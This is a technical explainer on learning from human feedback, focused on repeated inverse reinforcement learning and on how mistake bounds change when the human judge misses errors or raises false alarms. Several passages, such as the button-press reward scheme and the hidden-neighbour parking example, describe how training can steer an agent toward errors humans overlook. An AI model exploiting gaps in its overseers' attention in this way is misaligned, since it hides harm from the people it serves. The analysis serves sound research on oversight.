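# Learning from human feedback when the human misses some of the agent's errors

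## How a human's judgement of an agent becomes a learning signal

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to behave from a person's reactions to what it does. The agent might steer a robot or write text, and the person may show it what to do, stop it, correct it, or say which of two attempts was better. People use this approach mainly when nobody can write down in advance what good behaviour is, and it has been decisive in training large language models. It depends on the person's judgement, and people overlook things. If a driving instructor is checking the mirror when a pupil cuts a corner, the instructor says nothing, and the pupil may take the silence for approval.

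### States, policies and loss

At each moment, a self-parking car is in some state, made up of its position, its angle and its distance from neighbouring cars. It takes an action, such as turning the wheel or rolling back, which leads to a new state, with some chance involved. Researchers describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A full description lists the states, the actions, those probabilities, the likely starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function assigns each state a number according to how good it is. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

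A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Its value is the reward that it can be expected to bring over time. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

V(π) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where π is the policy and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest value that any policy can reach, whatever the starting state.

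The loss of a policy is the value that it gives up by comparison:

loss(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Both values are averages over the starting positions, and both use the human's true reward function. The tolerance, ε, is the largest loss that still counts as acceptable, and an error is a policy whose loss exceeds it. (A single action can be an error too. Its loss is the value that the agent gives up by taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards.)

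Suppose the best way of parking has a value of 0.90 and the tolerance is 0.05. A policy that leaves the car slightly crooked has a value of 0.86, so its loss is 0.04 and it is not an error. A policy that parks neatly but boxes in the car behind has a value of 0.60 and a loss of 0.30, so it is an error whether or not anyone notices. But because the loss is averaged over starting positions, a policy that boxes in the car behind from only one starting position in twenty, and parks perfectly from the rest, has a loss of 0.015 and is not counted as an error.

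### Inferring what the person wants

In this example somebody knew the reward function, but usually nobody can write it down. Amin and colleagues, who give the example of the boxed-in neighbour, point out that a programmer can easily reward a car for getting into the space, while courtesy towards other drivers is hard to specify. An agent that maximises an incomplete reward function may score very well on it but badly on what the person actually wants. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points.

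One way round the difficulty is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. The person gives a demonstration, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. However, too many reward functions fit the demonstration. Amin and Singh (2016) trace this to three causes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

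If every state carries the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward function "explains" any demonstration whatever. Units are arbitrary as well: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Neither of these matters much in practice. (The freedom to rescale disappears once the person's own reward is added to a task reward of known size, as in the 2017 paper, because doubling one part of a sum can change which policy is best.)

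The remaining cause is a real lack of evidence. Amin and Singh describe a walker in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too and the walker passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Observing the walker in this one maze can't distinguish the two explanations. If the walls are moved, the walker may start heading for y when x is far away, which would show that y is also rewarding. Similarly, in the parking case, someone who leaves a wide gap to the next car may be thinking of the neighbour, or only of opening their own door.

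More demonstrations in more varied situations reduce this ambiguity, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, that the agent struggles to outdo the person it learns from, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging a task is easier than demonstrating it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human with a sports coach who could not match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help. In this approach, the agent acts and the person reacts to what it did. What the agent can learn from a reaction depends on how reliable one assumes the person to be.

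### Three models of the judge

The simplest model of the human is a perfect judge, who objects to every error and to nothing else. The judge only has to say whether the loss exceeds ε, not how large it is. Researchers like this model because a computer with a known reward function can simulate the judge and produce as many correct verdicts as an experiment needs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) include such a judge in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons. It always picks whichever of two clips of behaviour has the higher total reward. They also call it unrealistic to test a method on that judge alone.

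A second model is the noisy judge, who errs in both directions, sometimes approving what is bad and sometimes objecting to what is good. The commonest version makes the probability of preferring clip A to clip B

exp(β × reward of A) / [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]

Here β measures how rational the judge is. At β = 0 the judge answers at random, and as β grows without limit the judge becomes perfect. In between, most wrong answers fall on close calls. A cruder model reverses a fixed share of a perfect judge's answers, easy and hard alike. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from comparisons, says that noise on close calls leaves the judge unbiased, while random reversals produce answers that no reward function can explain. Lee and colleagues simulated both judges on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with the cruder judge reversing 10 per cent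 of its answers. The two learning algorithms they tried did fairly well with correct answers but often poorly with either faulty judge.

Repetition can wash out noise of this kind, provided the slips are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, assume a teacher who judges each action correctly with probability C, and take the probability that an action is good to be

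C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of objections. They set C at 0.7. One net approval then makes the action 70 per cent likely to be good, and three make it about 93 per cent likely. The authors concede that the independence is only an approximation, since a person who has misjudged a particular action once will probably misjudge it again.

In the third model the human misses some errors but never raises a false alarm, that is, never objects to behaviour whose loss is within the tolerance. Call this person the overlooking judge. The miss rate, m, is the probability that he or she fails to object to an error. Four combinations of behaviour and reaction are possible:

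| | Human objects | Human is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** (loss above ε) | Counted mistake: probability 1 − m | Unnoticed error: probability m |
| **No error** (loss within ε) | False alarm: probability 0 | Deserved silence: probability 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. The human objects only to errors, so an objection (left-hand column) proves that the agent made one. The human may stay silent (right-hand column) whether or not the agent made an error, so the agent cannot tell from silence whether it did.

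How much the ambiguity matters depends on m and on how common errors are. Suppose 20 of 100 policies are errors and an overlooking judge misses half of them. The judge objects to 10 policies, all of them errors, and lets 90 pass, of which 10 are errors. Silence therefore lowers the probability of an error from 20 to about 11 per cent. With a perfect judge, it would fall to zero. A noisy judge who is right 70 per cent of the time would object to 14 of the errors and 24 of the 80 acceptable policies. Only 37 per cent of the policies this judge objected to would be errors, as would about 10 per cent of those the judge let pass. On these numbers, silence is about equally informative from either imperfect judge, but an objection from the overlooking judge is stronger evidence of an error.

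Watching the same policy again helps only if the judge misses errors at random. If a judge misses half of all errors at random, the probability of an error is below 1 per cent after five viewings in which the judge reports no error. If the judge instead misses half because they are of a kind the judge does not recognise, the probability is 11 per cent after five such viewings and still 11 per cent after fifty. Both judges have the same miss rate, which is a reason to find out why a judge misses errors before relying on that rate.

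### What a learner can do with silence

In what Amin, Jiang and Singh call repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets a demonstration only after the human has objected. They assume that a suboptimal policy arguably should not be treated as a mistake if the human fails to realise it is suboptimal, so they do not count the cases in the upper right-hand cell of the table. This settles which errors count, but does not by itself settle how the agent should interpret the human's silence. A learner can treat that silence in three ways.

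The agent can ignore silence and learn only from explicit reactions. The formula with Δ does this, because a missing comment changes neither the approvals nor the objections. When the human misses an error, the agent learns nothing false from the silence, but it isn't corrected either and may repeat the error.

A learner can also infer something from silence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a person standing beside a robot as choosing between switching it off and doing nothing. Doing nothing amounts to choosing the robot's planned path over stopping where it is. The robot can therefore count the silence as evidence about the reward function, using the same exponential formula as for two clips. However, a plan can be better than stopping and still be an error. The formula allows for imperfect choices, but it has no separate term for a person who was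 not looking.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. Zhang and colleagues report research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, others mostly punished, and some hardly reacted. Silence therefore suggests disapproval if the trainer mostly rewards, but approval if the trainer mostly punishes.

A learner that interprets a person's silence must take account of what the person was told. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers watch recorded games of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers stayed silent 30 per cent of the time. The researchers then told half of them that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. On one of the two boards, an agent averaged 413 points over 1,000 games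 when it learned from feedback given before these instructions, 371 with feedback from the first group, 410 with feedback from the second, and 354 with no teacher. The first group had also been told to press "correct" only when sure that the action was the best one, which may explain some of the drop from 413 to 371.

Zhang and colleagues describe a method from 2011 in which the trainer's button presses serve directly as the reward: +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval, and 0 when the trainer does nothing. Because the agent maximises its total reward, it does better when the trainer does nothing than when the trainer disapproves. Suppose it parks a car so that the next car is boxed in. It gets −0.5 if the trainer notices and disapproves, but 0 if the trainer overlooks the error, the same as for acceptable parking that drew no response. Approval would still earn a higher reward. But where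 approval is rare, or where the trainer approves of what merely looks right, training can push the agent away from the errors that people see and towards the ones they miss. Kaufmann and colleagues list this exploitation of errors in human judgement among the disputed dangers of learning from human feedback.

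## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the setting in which the assumption was made

Amin and colleagues start from the observation that people carry some of their aims from one task to the next. Someone who fetches coffee, drives to work and talks to coworkers has a different goal each time, but always wants to stay healthy, remain solvent and obey the law. In their model, an agent performs a series of tasks for the same human, and whenever it surprises the human by acting badly, the human shows it what to do.

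### A private reward added to every task

The human's reward function in each task is a sum, θ* + R. The task reward, R, is specific to the task, and the agent knows it. In parking, R might reward the car for getting into the space. The agent does not know θ*, the human's own part of the reward, which stays the same in all tasks and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. Both R and θ* are lists of numbers, one for each state, and every number in θ* lies between −1 and 1.

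Tasks may also differ in their starting positions and in where each action leads, but the agent knows these too. If it knew θ*, it could calculate the best policy for any task.

Each round begins when "nature", meaning whatever decides which tasks come up, picks a task. In the proofs, nature may be an adversary that picks the tasks the agent is most likely to get wrong. The agent proposes a policy. If the policy's loss is within the tolerance ε, the human is satisfied and gives no demonstration. If the loss exceeds ε, the human objects and demonstrates an optimal policy for the task.

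### Measuring loss by where the agent spends its time

To calculate the loss, Amin and colleagues use the occupancy of each state, which is the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends there:

η(s) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over all steps t at which the agent is in state s

Early steps weigh more than late ones, and the occupancies of all states add up to 1. The value of a policy is then the reward of each state times its occupancy, added up over the states. If a dot stands for this multiplying and adding, the loss is

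loss = (θ* + R) · (η* − η)

where η* is the occupancy of the optimal policy and η that of the agent's.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a car can park in two ways. Under the quick policy, the car gets into the space in one step but boxes in the neighbour. Under the careful policy, it manoeuvres on the road for two steps and then parks with room to spare.

| State | Quick policy's occupancy | Careful policy's occupancy | R | θ* |
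|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked, neighbour boxed in | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Parked, neighbour free to leave | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

The quick policy scores 1 on the task reward alone, and the careful one scores 0.81. Adding θ* lowers the quick policy's score to 0.5 and leaves the careful one's at 0.81, so the quick policy has a loss of 0.31.

The demonstration is also an occupancy, because a complete policy would include instructions for states the car can never reach from its starting position, and it would be unreasonable to expect the human to supply those.

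### What the human has to judge

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human only provides demonstrations. In the repeated setting, the human must also evaluate the agent's policies. Amin and colleagues give two reasons for thinking this extra demand is reasonable, in a paragraph headed "On human supervision". First, the human needs to give only a yes-or-no signal, not the size of the loss. Second, if a policy is suboptimal but the human fails to realise it, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". They add that the human can stop supervising once the agent has identified θ*.

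The human may find it hard to work out which yes-or-no signal to send, even though sending it is easy. In the parking example, the human has to notice that the neighbour cannot get out and weigh this against the two extra steps that courtesy takes. With a loss of 0.31 and a tolerance of 0.05, most people would probably get it right. With a loss of 0.06 and the same tolerance, they would need to know the difference between the two policies, averaged over all starting positions, to within a hundredth.

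The remark about unrealised suboptimality addresses the possibility that the human gets the answer wrong, but the mathematics does not model that possibility. In the algorithm, the human objects exactly when the loss under the true θ* exceeds ε, so every error is noticed and counted as a mistake. The theorems therefore do not depend on the remark. It is a claim about which errors ought to count, and the paper leaves open both whether the claim is right and what happens to the guarantees when a human misses errors.

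The wording of the agent's aim makes this easy to overlook. Amin and colleagues want the agent to minimise the number of tasks in which it surprises the human by acting suboptimally. Unless the human is a perfect judge, the tasks that surprise them can differ from the tasks the agent does badly.

The conference published three anonymous reviews of the paper by Amin and colleagues. One reviewer, who thought the theory valuable, wrote that a concrete example would better support the claims in the passage on supervision about what is reasonable. The same reviewer found the examples in the introduction too broad and "a little too 'strong AI'". Another also asked for a concrete example, and thought it too early to tell whether the approach would be practical for interesting problems. The third would have liked some experiments. The published paper uses the example of the car that boxes in its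 neighbours only to explain how θ* differs from R. It has no example of a person judging a policy or failing to see what is wrong with one.

### Keeping an ellipsoid of possible rewards

Adding the same constant to every state's reward changes no decision, because the occupancies always add up to 1. The agent can therefore fix the reward of one reference state at 0, which leaves d unknown numbers, where d is one less than the number of states. At first, θ* could be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube whose sides run from −1 to 1.

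Each demonstration rules out part of the cube. Keeping track of the exact shape that remains would be awkward, so the agent encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and works with that. The algorithm of Amin and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Enclose the cube in the smallest possible ellipsoid, which is a ball of radius √d.
2. In each task, treat the centre c of the current ellipsoid as if it were θ*, and propose the policy that is best for c + R.
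3. If the human does not object, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If the human objects and demonstrates η*, discard every candidate θ for which (θ − c) · (η* − η) is negative.
5. Enclose what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid and carry on with its centre.

(The printed version omits R in the second step, but the proof and the later version of the algorithm include it.)

Because of the third step, the algorithm learns nothing from the judge's silence. Silence from a perfect judge would rule out some candidates for θ*, because it means that no other policy can beat the agent's by more than ε under the true reward function. The algorithm does not use this information, so it cannot draw a false conclusion from an imperfect judge's silence.

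In the parking example the road can serve as the reference state, so the only unknowns are the private rewards for boxing in the neighbour and for leaving room. The ellipsoid begins as a circle of radius √2 around (0, 0). Both private rewards are zero at this centre, so the agent uses the task reward alone and picks the quick policy. The human objects and demonstrates the careful one. The agent then keeps only the candidates in which 0.81 times the reward for leaving room is at least as large as the reward for boxing in. It encloses the remaining half of the circle in a new ellipse centred at about (−0.37, 0.30). Under this estimate the quick policy is worth 0.63 and the careful one 1.05, so the agent parks carefully from now on.

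### Why the mistakes run out

Amin and colleagues prove that this agent makes at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks nature sets and however unkindly it picks them. The proof compares how much each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid with how far the ellipsoid can shrink altogether.

Write Δ for η* − η. When the human objects, the loss exceeds the tolerance:

(θ* + R) · Δ > ε

The agent chose its policy because no other was better for c + R. By that measure the demonstrated policy has no advantage:

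(c + R) · Δ ≤ 0

Subtracting one line from the other gets rid of R:

(θ* − c) · Δ > ε

So θ* always lies on the side of the cut that the agent keeps. Because R has dropped out, this is true even if the task reward changes every time.

The cut goes through the centre and removes half of the ellipsoid. The new ellipsoid has to extend a little beyond the remaining half, but by a standard result from linear programming its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume. Each mistake reduces the volume by at least 15 per cent with two unknowns, but may reduce it by as little as 4 per cent with ten, so more unknowns allow more mistakes.

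The shrinking has to end because no cut comes too close to θ*. If the agent discards some θ, then (θ − c) · Δ is negative, and together with the last inequality this gives

(θ* − θ) · Δ > ε

The absolute values of the entries of Δ add up to at most 2, since each of the two occupancies adds up to at most 1. Therefore θ differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one state, so a candidate within ε/2 of θ* in every state always survives. Even if θ* is in a corner of the original cube, the surviving candidates inside the cube include a ball of radius ε/4.

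The ellipsoid therefore starts as a ball of radius √d and never has less volume than a ball of radius ε/4. In d dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. If M is the number of mistakes, taking logarithms gives

M / (2(d + 1)) ≤ d · ln(4√d/ε)

and multiplying by 2(d + 1) gives the bound.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 56 mistakes for two unknowns, 1,217 for ten and about 135,000 for a hundred. For ten unknowns, making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only about 500 mistakes. The number of possible policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states, does not affect the bound. If the reward depends on a few features of the state, such as speed and distance from the kerb, d is the number of features, so a problem with a huge number of states may still have a modest bound.

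Amin and colleagues show that an adversary can force any learner to make at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary tests one state at a time by offering a choice between an option worth nothing and an option that leads to state j. The agent has to decide whether θ*(j) + R(j) is positive. The adversary sets R(j) so that yes and no are equally likely given what the agent has learned. The agent is therefore wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range in which θ*(j) can lie. The adversary goes through all d states, then starts again with new task rewards, until the ranges are about as narrow as the tolerance.

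For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.05, this argument gives a lower bound of 7.5 mistakes on average. The best possible guarantee lies between 7.5 and 1,217 mistakes, so a better algorithm or a sharper proof might narrow the range.

### Letting the agent choose the tasks

The adversary gets its power from asking about one state at a time, but an agent that can choose the tasks can ask about every state at once. Amin and colleagues let the agent set up an environment in which every state offers two actions: stay there for good, or move to the reference state, whose reward is 0. If the human would stay in state s, then θ*(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if the human would leave, it is at most 0. A single demonstration shows which of these holds for each state. The agent then adjusts R and asks again, each time halving the range of possible values for every entry of θ*. After n demonstrations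 it knows each entry to within 2^(−n). Five demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.05, however many states there are.

Amin and Singh had already obtained a similar result by changing only the environment, as when they moved the walls of their maze. They also considered a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. For this learner, a greedy rule that always picks the most informative environment next comes close to the best possible selection.

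In this arrangement the human demonstrates in every task and never judges the agent, so the human can't overlook the agent's errors. But the human has to perform a series of artificial tasks on request, in environments the agent designs. It is hard to imagine doing this for driving outside a simulator.

### Few mistakes without knowledge of the reward

When nature chooses the tasks, an agent can stop making mistakes long before it has learned θ*. In the parking example, the agent's estimate after one correction is (−0.37, 0.30), while the truth is (−0.5, 0). As long as nature repeats the same parking task, the agent makes no more errors and its estimate doesn't improve. Suppose nature then changes the task reward for parking to −0.2, perhaps because the space has an expensive meter, while the task reward for driving on is 0. The agent estimates the total reward for being parked with room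 to spare as +0.10, so it parks, although the true reward is −0.2. The car has an occupancy of 0.81 in that state, so the loss is about 0.16, which counts as another error.

Amin and colleagues show that if no task could make the agent err, however it breaks ties between policies, then its estimate c is within ε of θ* in every state. Suppose instead that c were off by more than ε in some state j. Nature could set R = −c, so that by the agent's estimate every state would have a total reward of zero and all policies would tie. Offered a choice between nothing and state j, the agent could pick either, but their true values would differ by more than ε. The agent could therefore still err, contrary to the assumption.

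This condition concerns every task that nature could set. A long run without objections does not establish it, even with a perfect judge, because the same tasks may have been repeated. Whether the human can eventually stop supervising therefore depends on a condition that the agent cannot bring about or easily check.

Amin and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed but the agent may choose the task reward. The agent can then set R = −c itself and so seek out its own mistakes. With suitable task rewards and tie-breaks, after a number of tasks of order d² · log(d/ε), its estimate is within

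ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread

of θ* in every state. K is the number of policies compared, and the spread is a measure of how much their occupancies vary in every direction. If all actions lead to the same place, the spread is zero and the agent learns nothing however many tasks it tries. A learner that wants to know θ* needs an environment in which its choices make a difference.

### Judging single actions

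So far the human has judged whole policies. A person watching a car usually sees one run of it, which may go well or badly by luck, and the total reward of one run doesn't show whether the policy is good. Amin and colleagues therefore also present a version in which the human checks each action separately. An action a in state s is an error if

Q*(s, a) < V*(s) − ε

where V*(s) is the optimal value from s onwards and Q*(s, a) is what remains of it if the agent takes action a first.

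This test is stricter than the earlier one. The policy that boxes in the car behind from one starting position in twenty passed the earlier test, with an average loss of 0.015. But if a single turn of the wheel causes the loss of 0.30 from that position, the human will object to the turn whenever the car starts there. A reviewer of Amin and colleagues' paper asked how an error in a state that the agent seldom reaches could show that its policy is suboptimal in the original sense. The published version treats the state where the agent went wrong as the starting position of a new task. The agent's policy has a loss above ε from that position, and the earlier proof still applies because nature may choose any starting position.

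The human's demonstration also begins in the state where the agent erred. Amin and colleagues give two arguments against beginning at the original starting position. First, the human might never reach the state that caused the trouble, which would make the demonstration irrelevant. Second, the comparison would suffer from selection bias. Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn only at the last corner, and gets that far only when traffic is light. The human then sees the error only in runs with light traffic. A human who starts afresh has average luck with the traffic and may collect less reward than the robot did despite its error, in which case comparing the two runs would teach the robot the wrong lesson.

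A demonstration from the state of the error is still a single run with some luck in it. The agent therefore waits until it has collected n errors and n demonstrations, averages their occupancies and makes one cut for the whole batch. Each demonstration lasts ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, rounded up, which comes to 55 when ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.9. Later steps count for so little that the human can leave them out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is then at most of order

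(d²/ε²) · log(d/(δε))

apart from a factor that grows more slowly still. Here d is the number of states.

Halving the tolerance ε now quadruples the main factor in the bound, whereas it adds only a fixed amount to the bound for whole policies. The constants are also very large. The batch size printed in the theorem is too small for the proof, which needs n to be about 288/ε² times a logarithm rather than 1/(32ε²) times that logarithm, though the order of the bound stays the same. With ten states, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the agent would have to collect about 1.3 million errors before each cut. The theorem establishes that the mistakes come to an end even when the human sees only single runs, but it is useless as an estimate of how much supervision anyone would need. The human would also have to check every action in all of those runs.

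### The same protocol in a driving simulator

Another group ran the experiments that the third reviewer found missing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) adapted the protocol to problems in which the reward function depends on a context, a set of facts that stay fixed during the task. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway and overtakes slower cars. The context determines whether speed or safety matters more and whether the car may leave the road. For example, an ambulance may leave the road if that gets it there faster, but a bus should not.

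The agent had to learn nine numbers that turn a context into rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In each round it received a new context and proposed a policy, and it got a demonstration only if the policy's value fell short of the optimum by more than ε. The number of demonstrations therefore equaled the number of mistakes.

Belogolovsky and colleagues compared the ellipsoid method with two descent methods, which start with a guess at the nine numbers and adjust it little by little so that the expert's behaviour scores better relative to what the agent would have done. One descent method calculates the direction of each adjustment, and the other estimates it from random changes to the guess. All three methods eventually matched the expert on contexts that were not used in training, but the descent methods needed fewer demonstrations.

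The theory had suggested that the ellipsoid method would need fewer demonstrations. When the expert reveals exact occupancies, the number it needs grows with log(1/ε), while the guaranteed bound for the descent methods grows with 1/ε². However, the ellipsoid method makes one cut per demonstration and never returns to it, whereas the descent methods went back over all earlier demonstrations until their guess settled. Belogolovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical results do not cover this reuse. The ellipsoid method probably leaves much of the information in each demonstration unused. The result does not count against the protocol, since all the methods learned to drive as the expert wanted under it.

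It also doesn't bear on the remark about unnoticed errors, because the "expert" was again a perfect judge, a simulation that compared the agent's value with the true optimum. In their theory, Belogolovsky and colleagues do allow the expert to judge and demonstrate by numbers that differ slightly from the true ones and drift over time, as long as no number is off by more than (1 − γ)ε/(8k), where k is the number of features. With γ at 0.9, a tolerance ε of 0.05 and three features, the permitted deviation is about 0.0002 on a scale from −1 to 1. This allows for small fluctuations in taste, but hardly for a person who misses an error.

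Belogolovsky and colleagues next ran experiments on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. They left out the ellipsoid method because it requires constant monitoring by an expert, which they say may not be available in real problems. Hospital records contain thousands of treatments that doctors chose, which can serve as demonstrations, but not the doctors' judgments of the treatments an agent would have proposed instead.

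## How many errors remain when the human misses some

Amin and colleagues' bound on mistakes assumes that the human objects to every error. If the human misses some, we can leave those errors out of the count, as the remark on supervision suggests, but the agent still loses value each time it makes one. How much it loses depends on which errors the human misses. The bounds below for missed errors and false alarms extend Amin and colleagues' proof and do not appear in their paper.

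### A thousand parking decisions

Suppose an agent has to decide a thousand times whether to take the same tight parking space or drive on. The human cares about two features, how shady a space is and how badly a car parked there blocks its neighbour. The human likes shade and dislikes blocking, so θ* = (0.5, −0.8). Driving on has the features (0, 0). The tight space is in full sun and blocks the neighbour completely, so its features are (0, 1). The task reward, R = (0, 0.4), gives the agent 0.4 for taking the space. The true value of taking it is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and driving on is worth 0, so the loss from taking it is 0.4, well above a tolerance of 0.1.

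The agent's first estimate of the private reward is the centre of the circle of candidates, c = (0, 0), so it values the space at 0.4 and takes it. A human who sees everything objects and drives on. The demonstrated features minus the agent's are Δ = (0, −1), so the agent discards every candidate that gives blocking a positive reward. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half of the circle has its centre at about (0, −0.47). The agent now values the space at −0.47 + 0.4 = −0.07 and drives on in the other 999 tasks, so the total loss is 0.4.

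Now suppose a wall hides the neighbouring car, so the human can't tell that the agent is blocking anyone and never objects. Because the algorithm learns only when the human objects, its estimate stays at (0, 0) and the agent takes the space a thousand times, for a total loss of 400. Yet it has made no counted mistakes, so by that measure it did better than with the attentive human, where it made one.

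The human's silence did no lasting damage. If somebody knocks down the wall after 300 tasks, the human objects at the next one and the agent drives on from then on, with a total loss of about 120. A learner that assumed the human was a perfect judge would rule out the true private reward for blocking, which is −0.8. From the first silence it would infer that driving on is better by at most 0.1, and hence that the private reward for blocking is at least −0.5.

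### From objections to errors

The old bound still limits the number of objections, even if an adversary decides which errors the human misses, as long as every objection follows a real error and comes with an optimal demonstration. The ellipsoid does not change in tasks where the human stays silent, so removing those tasks leaves a series that could have occurred with a perfect judge, and the old bound applies to that series. For two features and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent therefore receives at most 48 objections.

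Suppose the human notices each error with probability at least p, whatever has happened before. The expected number of objections is then at least p times the expected number of errors. Since there can be at most 48 objections, the expected number of errors is at most 48/p. This bound is 96 if the human notices half the errors and 480 if the human notices one in ten. In the parking example, a human who notices one error in ten will on average object to the tenth, after a total loss of 4.

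The probability p has to hold for each error separately, and an average is not enough. The human behind the wall might notice nine errors in ten across all the agent's tasks and still never notice this one. Nor is it enough that the human always has some chance of noticing. Suppose people get used to what they see, so that the chance of noticing the blocked neighbour is 1/4 the first time, 1/9 the second time, 1/16 the third time, and so on. The chance that the human never notices is

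3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

so half of such humans would let the agent block the neighbour for ever.

A human may also pass over an error because another one seems more pressing. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, study a learner that shows an expert several answers at once. In one of their examples, the expert sees a sequence of video frames from a car, each labelled with the driving action that the learner proposes. The expert accepts the sequence if every action is right, and otherwise corrects one wrong action and may ignore the rest. Dasgupta and Luby prove that the learner reaches any desired error rate however the expert chooses what to correct. The number of rounds that this takes is at most of the order of

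(c / error rate) · log(number of candidates / chance of failure)

where c is the number of answers in each batch. The expert's choice does affect the speed. In a simple example, an expert who always corrects the most glaring flaw needs c/2 rounds to bring the error rate down to a half, while corrections picked at random would do it in a small number of rounds that does not grow with c.

In this model, the learner treats an uncorrected answer as correct only if the expert accepts the batch containing it. An overlooked error therefore does no harm unless the expert accepts its batch. If that happens, the learner learns the error and the guarantee no longer applies.

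### Small losses and hidden ones

People may miss an error because little is at stake. Suppose the human notices every loss above some level B, larger than the tolerance ε, and no loss below it. The human then behaves exactly like a perfect judge with a tolerance of B, so B replaces ε in the bound. With two features, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the maximum number of objections from 48 to 35, but only because the bound no longer covers errors with losses between 0.1 and 0.3.

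Errors the human misses can recur forever. If the task reward for the tight space is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the loss from taking it is 0.2. A human who sees everything would object twice, and the total loss would again be 0.4. A human who notices only losses above 0.3 would never object, and the total loss after a thousand tasks would be 200. This human still limits the damage, because no loss above 0.3 can recur without an objection.

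There is no such ceiling when the human can't see a whole feature. The number of errors can then grow in proportion to the number of tasks, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Suppose the task reward is 0, so that only the human's private reward for blocking matters. That reward may be −0.8, or +0.8 if the human owns both cars and wants to protect the other one from thieves. A human who can't see the other car reacts the same way in both cases, so the agent can't tell which case it is in. Whatever it does in a task, it loses 0.8 in one of the two cases. Over a thousand tasks the losses in the two cases add up to 800, so in at least one of them the agent loses 400 or more. It could do better only with information from another source, such as a complaint from the neighbour.

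### When the human can stop watching

Amin and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that once no task could make the agent err, the agent's estimate is within ε of θ*, so the human can stop supervising. A human who misses errors can tell only that they no longer notice any, and some tasks might still make the agent err.

If the human misses errors at random, the proposition still holds. Every possible error has some chance of drawing an objection, so if no task could lead to an objection, no task could lead to an error. However, being confident of this requires a longer period without objections. If the human notices only losses above B, the same proof shows that the estimate is within B of the truth, so the agent learns θ* less precisely.

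The proposition fails for a human with a blind spot. Suppose the agent has learned that shade is worth 0.5 but still puts the private reward for blocking at 0, when it is really −0.8. The original proof would now construct a task that exposes this error, with R = (−0.5, 0), so that the agent values everything at 0, and a choice between driving on and blocking somebody. The agent may choose to block and lose 0.8. In the original setting the human would then object, which contradicts the assumption that no more mistakes are possible. The human behind the wall doesn't object, so there is no contradiction.

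The identification result and the remark on supervision need different meanings of "mistake". The identification result holds if a mistake is any error, noticed or not, but then nobody can check its condition, because the human can't see some of the errors. If only noticed errors count, the human can in principle check the condition, but it no longer implies that the agent has learned θ*.

### False alarms do a different kind of damage

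So far the human has objected only to real errors. Suppose the human now objects to a policy whose loss is within the tolerance, but still demonstrates an optimal one. The optimal policy is at least as good as the agent's, so

(θ* + R) · Δ ≥ 0

Subtracting as in the original proof gives (θ* − c) · Δ ≥ 0, so the cut keeps θ*. The original proof had ε instead of 0 on the right-hand side, and this margin also kept candidates close to θ* from being removed. Without the margin, a cut can pass arbitrarily close to θ*, so the ellipsoid can shrink indefinitely and the number of objections has no limit. If the human objects to every loss above zero, the adversary that halves the range of each private reward can continue forever.

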